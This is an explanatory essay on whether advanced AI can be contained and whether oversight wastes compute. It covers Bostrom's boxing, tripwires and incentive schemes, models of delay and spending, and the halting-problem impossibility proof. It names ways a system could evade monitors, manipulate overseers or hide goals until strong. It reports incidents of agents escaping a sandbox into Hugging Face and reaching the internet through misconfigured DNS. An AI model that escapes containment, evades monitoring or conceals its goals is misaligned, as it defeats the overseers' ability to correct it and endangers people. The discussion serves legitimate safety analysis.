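# Can advanced AI be contained, and does overseeing it waste computing power?

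## The dispute over containing AI and the terms it uses

AI containment is the practice of restricting what an AI system can reach or affect. A developer may run a new system on computers without an internet connection, block some of its answers, or train it without material on dangerous subjects. Some critics hold that containment is futile because a sufficiently capable system will escape any enclosure people can build. Others add that it is wasteful because the computers used to guard a system could be doing more useful work. Defenders reply that an uncontained system could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and that developers have no dependable substitute for containment yet. The dispute involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a limit holds, what is given up to maintain it, and whether the protection justifies that loss.

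### Compute and why developers run short of it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), hours on specialised chips, or money. During training, a developer feeds data to a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of training that involves a lot of inference. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards success, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Many models also produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before the answer or action. The longer it is, the more inference it takes.

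In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's compute among capability research, safety research and customer service, which all run on the same kind of hardware. His reference case gives them 50, 5 and 45 per cent respectively. While a chip is being used for safety research, it can't serve customers or help develop the next model. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

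OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is in a similar position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has long called the shortage of compute the largest obstacle to the company's growth, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI не успява да постигне целите за приходи и потребители преди IPO-то* (2026), a Bulgarian account of Wall Street Journal reporting. He committed the company to about $600 billion of future spending, and its finance chief worried that revenue might not grow fast enough to pay for it. OpenAI's staff also compete with customers for inference. Its researchers each use around $600 of it a day, and a few use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (2026).

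Computing power is less interchangeable than the word "fungible" suggests. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and Gan gives the example of compute built for training after the training has ended. Using chips for an hour of oversight therefore means giving up other uses, but how much is lost depends on what else those particular chips could have done.

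### Containment, oversight and alignment

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Any measure that restricts what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever the system wants | A garden fence, which stops a friendly dog and a fierce one alike |
| Isolation | Containment by running a system in a closed environment (a sandbox) without access to outside networks | An exam hall where candidates hand in their phones at the door |
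| Capability limitation | Keeping a system from having or using an ability, by filtering its training data, blocking its outputs or capping its training | A speed limiter in a delivery van |
| Oversight | Watching what a system does, through people or other AI systems, so that someone can step in | A lifeguard at a swimming pool |
| Alignment | Making a system want, or reliably do, what its developers intend | A cashier who would not steal from an unwatched till |

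The main distinction is between alignment, which tries to shape an AI system's motivations, and all other approaches. John Danaher, a philosopher who summarised much of the early literature, wrote in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) that capability control should leave a system unable to pose a threat "whatever its motivations might be".

Oversight should be treated separately from containment, because monitoring an AI doesn't restrain it until someone acts on the findings. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith compares oversight to a prison's guards and containment to its bars, which are a fixed part of the building. Guards must also be paid for every shift, and overseeing AI similarly requires extra compute. Monitoring overhead is this extra compute as a share of the compute being monitored. OpenAI has put its overhead at about 20 per cent of the monitored inference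 compute, not of all its chips or its budget, as Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* (2026) explains.

Three more terms concern the industry as a whole. Pacing means slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. A compute cap is a limit, set by law or agreement, on the compute anyone may use to train or run a model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and change it. The developer cannot put such a model back in a sandbox.

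### From the boxed AI to Bostrom's list

Both the idea of keeping an AI in a box and doubts about it are older than any system that would need one. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement intrinsically impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he argued, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, turned the same worry into a role-play called the AI-box experiment, in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. By 2012 researchers were publishing designs for a safer box, many of them centred on an "oracle", a system that only answers questions.

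The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this material together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, named for a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. He divided the ways of controlling such a system into motivation selection, which corresponds to alignment, and capability control, of which he listed four kinds. Danaher, summarizing the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains how each would work and where Bostrom expected it to fail.

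Boxing restricts the channels between the system and the world. A physical box removes robot arms and network cables. It might also need a metal cage to block radio waves, which a computer can generate by moving electrons around in its processor. An informational box limits what passes in and out, in the extreme case to typed questions and "yes" or "no" answers. Bostrom objected that somebody has to read the answers, and people can be manipulated. He also noted that a boxed system is less useful, which some sponsors would not accept.

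Incentive methods set up an AI's environment so that it gains more by cooperating. In Bostrom's most developed example, the AI values secret numerical tokens that its operators hand over one at a time. The next token is always worth 99 per cent of the remaining value. Suppose that the risk of forfeiting it is below 1 per cent if the AI cooperates and at least 2 per cent if it defects, and that forfeiture ends the supply. Cooperation is then always worth slightly more, at over 0.9801 (0.99 × 0.99) of the remaining value, compared with at most 0.98 for defection. The scheme depends on the AI trusting its operators and on the operators being able to tell whether its work benefits them.

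Stunting, which corresponds to capability limitation, means giving a system slow hardware, little memory, or data from a single narrow field. Bostrom thought heavy stunting would leave just another piece of dull software, while a lightly stunted system might overcome its limits, perhaps by inferring facts its designers believed they had withheld. Tripwires are automatic checks that shut a project down when they detect an attempt to communicate, a sudden new ability, or a suspicious change in internal processing. A clever system might evade them, and developers might weaken them after losing patience with alarms that keep halting their work.

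Bostrom still thought such limits valuable in the early stages of development, and insisted that they be in place before a system became superintelligent. But in remarks carried by Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he said no one should expect to keep such a system "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds that boxes, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer may meanwhile release one without limits. For both reasons, capability control can allow time for alignment but cannot replace it.

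### The argument that containment is futile and wasteful

In premise form, the case against containment runs as follows.

1. No one can hold an AI system that is capable enough.
2. Attempts to hold it use compute.
3. That compute would otherwise produce valuable progress.
4. Developers should therefore drop containment.

No prominent author appears to have published the argument in full. Its parts have different owners, several of whom would reject the conclusion.

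The best-known defender of the futility premise is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI and that capability controls are "at best temporary safety measures". He also comes closest to linking futility with wasted resources, noting that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest resources in it. However, he regards control as important, and his concern is the danger to humanity. His claim is also about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he accepts that a program for noughts and crosses is controllable in every sense. Others doubt that even a superintelligence would be impossible to control. The reading-group guide quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had given too little attention to pulling the plug, if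 necessary at the power station.

The premises about compute come from economics. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes safety protocols as an "alignment tax" that uses computation and time and slows development. This is the closest scholarly wording to the claim that oversight wastes computing power, though the paper is about the catastrophe that a race to avoid the tax could cause. The size of the tax is disputed. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the safety rules under discussion in the United States would add 1 to 2 per cent to developers' costs, and *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* begins by questioning how he measured this.

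Even a heavy tax need not slow progress in proportion. Gan's model assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, though he varies this assumption elsewhere. On that assumption, a laboratory that moved a tenth of its research compute to safety would slow its research by about 5 per cent. If it took the same amount of compute from customers instead, the next model would arrive on the original date, but customers would have less compute.

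The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. A limit that will fail against some future system may work on the present one, and a temporary limit is useful if people use the time well. Someone who believes a superintelligence can't be contained could just as reasonably decide not to build it. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, leans toward that view. He told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*.

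### The argument that containment is necessary for now

The opposing case has a similar shape.

1. An uncontained AI system could cause a catastrophe that no one can reverse.
2. Alignment is not yet reliable enough to prevent it.
3. Developers therefore need containment in the meantime.

Unlike its rival, this argument has prominent advocates who state it more or less in full. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, makes it under the heading "Containment is necessary". He distinguishes containing a system, meaning securing and controlling it, from aligning it, and he calls for both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states the second premise almost word for word. It says the company restricts what its models can access and do because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI trains its most capable models without live internet access and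 accepts that its safety requirements slow releases.

The weak point is the assumption that containment works well enough to fill the gap. Suleyman admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He adds that they would have to do it constantly and forever, which is hard to reconcile with containing it only "in the meantime". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI draws a narrower lesson from this. It no longer relies on sandboxing alone, and it combines several safeguards so that if one fails, others may still work.

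### Why futility and waste are separate claims

Whether a measure for containing AI works is a separate question from how much computing power it uses. In September 2026, isolation failed when a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a misconfigured DNS service, the part of a network that looks up addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

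The two halves of the argument against containment also tend to concern different measures. The classic doubts about whether a limit can hold are about isolation, which uses little compute. Leaving a cable unplugged takes almost no chip-hours, although it makes the system less useful. The complaint about compute applies mainly to oversight, where other models have to read the watched model's output. Evidence that sandboxes leak therefore does not show that monitoring wastes compute, and monitoring may use a lot of compute and still work.

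The resources a measure requires can still affect whether it works. Carlsmith separates the problem of resources for oversight from the chance that an advanced system will act in ways no human overseer can recognise. He considers the resource problem less fundamental, since enough compute can make automated oversight fast and thorough. A developer without the resources to check every action has to check a sample. If it checks one action in ten at random and a harmful plan takes three actions, there is about a 73 per cent chance that it will check none of them.

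## What delay costs and what it might prevent

Guarding an AI system slows its developer down when it takes compute or time that would have gone into the next model. How much that matters depends on what the next model would do. If it would cure diseases, more people die with every month of delay. But if it might kill everyone, a month's delay could save many more lives, provided that researchers use the time to lower the danger. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the best-known protest against delay on the grounds that it would lead to deaths. Two years later, tens of thousands of people signed a demand to stop development.

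### Andreessen's case against slowing down

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long essay about markets, energy and the meaning of life, includes a brief passage on AI. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He also calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. These include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*.

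1. AI will prevent deaths that people cannot yet prevent without it.
2. Slowing AI postpones the day when it starts to do so.
3. Some people will die in the interval who would otherwise have lived.
4. Causing those deaths by slowing AI is a form of murder.

Few people would accept the charge of murder as it stands. A medicines regulator that insists on trials also lets some patients die who might have lived, but hardly anyone calls that murder, because the regulator is trying to find out whether the drug kills more people than it saves. The predictions about saved lives are more plausible, but they leave out any deaths that AI might cause. Andreessen had dismissed that possibility four months earlier in another essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, calling the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "profound category error". Anyone who thinks that possibility has even a few per cent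 chance of happening has to weigh the deaths AI might cause against those it might prevent.

Andreessen also treats AI as a single thing that speeds up or slows down as a whole. The 404 Media writer accused him of "fighting a strawman", since most people who criticise AI companies like technology in general. A government could hold back superintelligence without restricting systems that read medical scans, which don't need to be superintelligent. It is unclear how many of the lives in question narrower systems could save, and much of the harm from delay depends on that number.

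### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". According to the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, they would lift the ban only once most scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public firmly supports building it. Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton all signed, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory explained in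 Asia Times that the group wants a global ban, unlike the campaigners who asked for a temporary pause in 2023.

Their reasoning can also be set out in steps.

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence.
2. It could do grave harm, up to and including human extinction.
3. No one has yet shown how to build it safely and keep control of it.
4. The people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it.
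5. Governments should therefore prohibit it until there is both a way to control it and public consent.

The organisers say that AI tools could still help solve pressing problems, so a signatory and Andreessen could agree about the scanner. But Andreessen wants development to continue unless someone shows that it should stop, while the signatories want a halt until someone shows that it can safely continue. The signatories also require public consent, so a superintelligence that every scientist judged safe would still fail their test if the public did not want it. At present the public seems wary. In poll results that Greg Colbourn posted beneath *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum notice by plex, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should wait until someone had proved it safe, and 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

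### The full argument for extinction risk

The Statement mentions extinction only in passing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised the AI-box experiment, and Nate Soares defend the claim at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published a shorter version, *The Problem*, the same year. The argument has five main steps.

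1. Human intelligence is not a ceiling. A machine can think faster than a person, copy itself and work without rest, so researchers who reach human level will probably pass it.
2. A system that is good at long, difficult tasks will behave as if it wants things. Completing such a task means steering towards a result and finding ways around obstacles, and training rewards exactly that.
3. The system will probably want the wrong things. Developers grow a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and they cannot choose or read off the goals that result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who use contraception.
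4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to take what people need to live, and to stop them from switching it off.
5. Developers get only one attempt. They can test a system while it is too weak to take over, but they need their methods to work on a system that is strong enough, and nobody will be left to learn from a failure.

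Critics mostly attack the claim about wrong goals. Developers can examine and correct a model throughout its training, which evolution could not do with people, and current models usually do what users ask. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system with other goals would also behave well while it was too weak to do otherwise. This is a serious reply, but it makes their claim hard to test, because good behaviour in current systems is then only weak evidence against it. The claim that developers must succeed on their only attempt is also weaker if systems improve gradually, because developers would then see small failures before large ones.

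Few researchers share the book's near-certainty, though many take the danger seriously. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), cites a survey of more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Someone who accepts these figures can reject the claim in the book's title and still favour a prohibition.

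In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that they still seem to favour building a superintelligence after a very long delay. He responds to their title by pointing out that everyone also dies, of age and disease, if nobody builds it.

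### Sutton and the case for succession

Yudkowsky, Soares and Andreessen all assume that replacing humanity would be a disaster, but disagree about whether it will happen. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award jointly for his work on reinforcement learning, does not share that assumption. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for a handover to AI instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no single authority that could decide how the world should go, and because researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level. He also expects the most intelligent beings to gain resources and power over time. He suggests that people could think of such machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

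If Sutton is right that the handover to AI is inevitable, limits on AI can only postpone it. Postponing something inevitable can still be worthwhile, as when medicine delays death. His more unusual claim is that the handover could be good. That depends on whether the successors would have lives worth having and whether they would let their predecessors live. Someone could accept machine successors in principle and still oppose the ones that careless training would produce, so even Sutton's view leaves a reason for delay.

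### A break-even example

Whether delaying advanced AI would save more lives than it loses depends on how much the delay lowers the chance of extinction. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, in a world of 8.2 billion. Suppose that an advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, but might instead kill everyone. Delaying it by a year would lose 62 million lives, and lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million on average. The delay would therefore save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points.

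This assumption is generous to Andreessen, since no technology could end all deaths overnight. Other assumptions move the threshold in both directions.

| Change to the example | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None: AI prevents every death at once | 0.76 points |
| AI prevents a third of deaths | 0.25 points |
| The chance of extinction at launch is 50 per cent, so half the time there would be nobody to save | 0.38 points |
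| Years of life count instead of lives, with 10 years lost per death and 40 per person in an extinction | 0.19 points |
| 82 billion future people count as much as those alive now | 0.07 points |
| The extra year brings a 0.5-point risk of some other catastrophe that AI would have averted | 1.26 points |

Each year of delay has to meet the threshold separately. A year in which nobody makes AI safer is worth nothing, however high the risk. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and a year of safety research removes a tenth of it, that year lowers the risk by one percentage point and is worth taking. At 5 per cent, the same research lowers the risk by half a point, which is too little in the basic example but more than enough if AI would prevent only a third of deaths. Removing a 5 per cent risk altogether would be worth a delay of nearly seven years.

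### Jones on growth and extinction

AI might raise incomes as well as save lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for higher incomes. In his simple model, society's only choice is how many years to use a powerful AI before stopping. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

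Each further year of using the AI raises income but carries a chance of losing everything. It is best to stop when the value of a year of life, divided by average annual consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average annual consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio today is about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, and they become less willing to gamble because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. They should therefore keep using the AI until the ratio reaches 10.

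How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as income grows. With a value of 1, known as log utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a value of 2 or more, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however high income gets.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI-driven growth | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
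|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 per cent | 2 per cent |

People with log utility would thus accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the target ratio drops to 5. Americans are already above that, and the best choice at every level of risk aversion in the table is to stop at once. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is. In a later version of the problem, which he calls "the Oppenheimer Question" in slides from a 2025 talk, AI again raises growth to 10 per cent but the danger comes only once. The acceptable risk is similar, at 33 per cent under log utility and about 2 per cent for more cautious people.

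If AI also makes people live longer, however, even highly risk-averse people should accept large risks. Unlike extra income, extra years of life don't lose their appeal as people grow richer, and they are "in the same units" as the lives at stake. Andreessen's argument is therefore much stronger when it rests on medicine rather than prosperity.

The forum post *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively about AI "a big if". In practice a few companies decide, and they collect much of the gain while everyone shares the risk. A more basic limitation is that the annual risk in the simple model never falls. Stopping in the model avoids the danger but gives researchers no chance to reduce it, so the model shows when to give up on a dangerous technology rather than how long to wait for a safer one.

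### Jones on how much to spend

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

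Jones gets from what people would pay to what they should spend by multiplying three numbers. He assumes that each 1 per cent increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent, that the risk itself is 1 per cent, and that remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The product (0.01 × 0.01 × 180) is 1.8 per cent, and his rough estimate of what to spend is close to 1.8 per cent of GDP.

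The full model gives a much higher figure. It includes a single danger, at the end of a ten-year period, with a 1 per cent chance of extinction if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the chance of extinction to about 0.67 per cent. This small reduction justifies so much spending only because the value of so many lives is enormous. With half the initial risk, the best share is 8.3 per cent. When Jones drew the uncertain parameters at random many times, the average best share exceeded 8 per cent, and in most cases spending at least 1 per cent was worthwhile. None of these results includes the value of future generations.

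The model's weak point is that nobody has measured how effective the spending would be. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, and it isn't clear that safety research could absorb that much and still produce results. When the initial risk is low and spending achieves little, the optimal spending in the model is zero. The model's percentages are shares of GDP, so they can't be compared directly with the 5 per cent of a laboratory's compute that Gan assigns to safety research. Still, they make it hard to call a safety measure wasteful merely because it is expensive.

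### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's 2014 book made him one of the best-known voices on the dangers of superintelligence, and his 2026 paper surprised many readers. He compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest version, people either launch it now or never do. The average person has 40 years left to live without it. If it is launched and doesn't kill everyone, medicine keeps people as healthy as a 20-year-old, and average life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, launching increases expected lifespan whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the gain is only 20 extra years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

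Since waiting is also an option, Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum GreaterWrong has tables of the best delay for many combinations of assumptions, and these are a selection.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never |
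| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for little benefit. Some results depend heavily on the assumptions, however. With a 50 per cent risk and a yearly reduction of 1 per cent, the best choice is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

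In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time before the technology is ready from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the technology is ready, when researchers can study the real system. The best pause therefore often lasts months or a few years. For example, if AI is five years away and carries a 20 per cent risk, one version gives a pause of about nine months. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It can even be right to hurry the earlier stage to reach the productive pause sooner.

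He also lists ways a pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive research into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Better chips and algorithms might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities when it ends. For these reasons, he does not claim that his models support any particular policy.

Much of the criticism concerns what the models count. They cover only the interests of people alive now, a restriction that Bostrom states openly. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even these people want more than long and healthy lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter pointed out that some outcomes, such as permanent servitude, are worse than death, and a third asked why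 other routes to longer life played so small a part. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the restricted view as a complete ethics, and that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom's model also uses too high a death rate. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which gives everyone an average of 40 more years. The actual rate is about 0.76 per cent, because most people are still young enough to be at little risk. A year's delay therefore means about 200 million deaths in his model instead of 62 million. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, putting the real death rate into Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. The true best delay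 would be somewhat shorter, since today's population will age while it waits. But over the short delays that Bostrom mostly favours, his assumption makes waiting look about three times as deadly as it is.

### How the price of compute changes the balance

Jones and Bostrom write as if one decision-maker were in charge. But developers compete, and each must divide its compute between making a system better and making it safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model this choice in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* and examine what happens when the price of compute rises or falls.

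In the model, each developer buys compute at a given price. The more it spends on performance relative to its rivals, the more likely it is to win the race. Spending on safety makes a disaster, which would hurt everyone, less likely. A number called θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute devoted to them, and that cheap compute leads a developer to quadruple the compute it devotes to each. Performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 40 per cent. If θ is 2, the odds halve, which lowers a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster to about 82 per cent. In this example, more expensive compute makes identical competitors safer if θ is above 1, because their cuts to dangerous performance more than make up for the lost safety research,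 and less safe if θ is below 1. The same trade-off applies when a compute cap, rather than a high price, makes developers cut back.

A government could also offer cheap compute to just one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can put safety first. Jensen and colleagues find that smaller subsidies often backfire. Helping a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals can lower safety overall, because the rivals neglect safety to keep up.

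These results come from solving the model at many sample points, and the three researchers acknowledge that the results are not strict proofs. They also depend on θ, for which nobody has a reliable estimate. Even so, the model shows that if better performance makes systems much harder to control, spending more compute on performance also makes it more likely that nobody will enjoy the progress it brings. People who complain that safety wastes compute overlook this risk when they assume that more compute for performance means more progress for everyone.

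### Disagreements about facts and about values

Entering Yudkowsky and Soares's beliefs in Bostrom's model gives a result close to the policy they advocate. If the initial risk is 99 per cent and safety research makes no progress, it is best never to launch. If progress is 1 per cent a year, the best time to launch is in 35 years. Since they too would like a safe superintelligence eventually, their disagreement with Bostrom is largely factual, about how dangerous the technology is and how quickly research can make it safer. Their disagreement with Andreessen is also factual, because he puts the risk near zero. Surveys record what experts believe about the danger, but no one can observe how often superintelligences kill their makers. The pace of safety research matters at least as much and has been studied far less. Another factual question is whether a government can impose a pause without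 driving research elsewhere, which evidence from other technologies could help to answer.

How much weight future people deserve is a question of values, and the answer can reverse the case for delay even when the facts stay the same. In a 2003 paper on the cost of delayed technology, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In 2026 he counted only people alive now. In one of the more cautious versions of that analysis, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice is to launch when the chance of extinction is still about 21 per cent. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) suggests that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

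Some of the conflict comes from people's circumstances. A dying patient has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Jones makes a similar point about income: the poor gain more from growth than the rich do, so they have more reason to accept risk for it. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favour speed, as Bostrom argues. But it would still make the choice for the poor and the sick, whereas the public consent that the signatories demand would let them make it themselves. None of the models counts that as a benefit, and none could settle the dispute with Sutton, who might accept every figure in them and still deny that a world run by machines is a loss.

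## The proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Some people who call containment futile rely on a mathematical proof. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) derives it from a limit on what any computer can work out, which Alan Turing discovered in the 1930s. The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), uses the same proof but claims more narrowly that "total containment" is impossible. Two of the researchers' own institutes described the result less carefully. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* makes the broad claim in its title but gives the narrower result in its text. IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* announced that the team had shown control to be impossible.

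### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts to 100, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1. For many programs, nobody knows whether they will stop. One example goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have never found such a number or proved that none exists. Running the program may not answer the question either, because if it is still going after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

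The halting problem is to write a single checker that determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Turing proved that this is impossible. Suppose a perfect checker existed. A programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". If Contrary is given its own code, the checker is wrong whichever answer it gives, so no perfect checker can exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

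### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligence as a program, R, that takes the state of the world as its input, D, and acts on the world according to its output. They divide the containment problem into two parts. The harming problem is to decide whether running R on D will harm people. A solution, written Harm(R, D), must always finish and give the right answer for every program and every input. The control problem is to block R if the answer is yes and let it run if the answer is no. This is more demanding than simply confining R, because it requires stopping everything harmful while allowing everything harmless.

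The proof has five steps.

1. Take any program T and any input I, and suppose that someone wants to know whether T will stop.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then does something that is certain to harm people.
3. T can do no harm by itself, because it is a computation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and only if T stops.
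4. Give HaltHarm to a perfect harm-checker. If the answer is "harmful", T stops. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
5. The harm-checker has now solved the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. No perfect harm-checker can exist.

For instance, if T is the program that searches the even numbers, HaltHarm might release a poisonous gas as soon as the search succeeds. A perfect harm-checker would have to settle a famous open question about prime numbers to determine whether anyone was in danger.

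The proof shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, in finite time and for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can imitate any other program, that its input can be as complex as the world, and that at least one harmful action is open to it. The argument doesn't depend on intelligence. An ordinary laptop can also imitate any other program if it has enough memory, so the theorem covers web browsers and spreadsheets too.

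### Every program and one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published the following month by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, accepts the logic but points out that nobody needs to check every program. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, engineers work out every day what particular programs will do. The impossibility proof shows that every checker gets some program wrong. It does not follow that there is a program every checker gets wrong, and a developer only has to check the systems it means to run.

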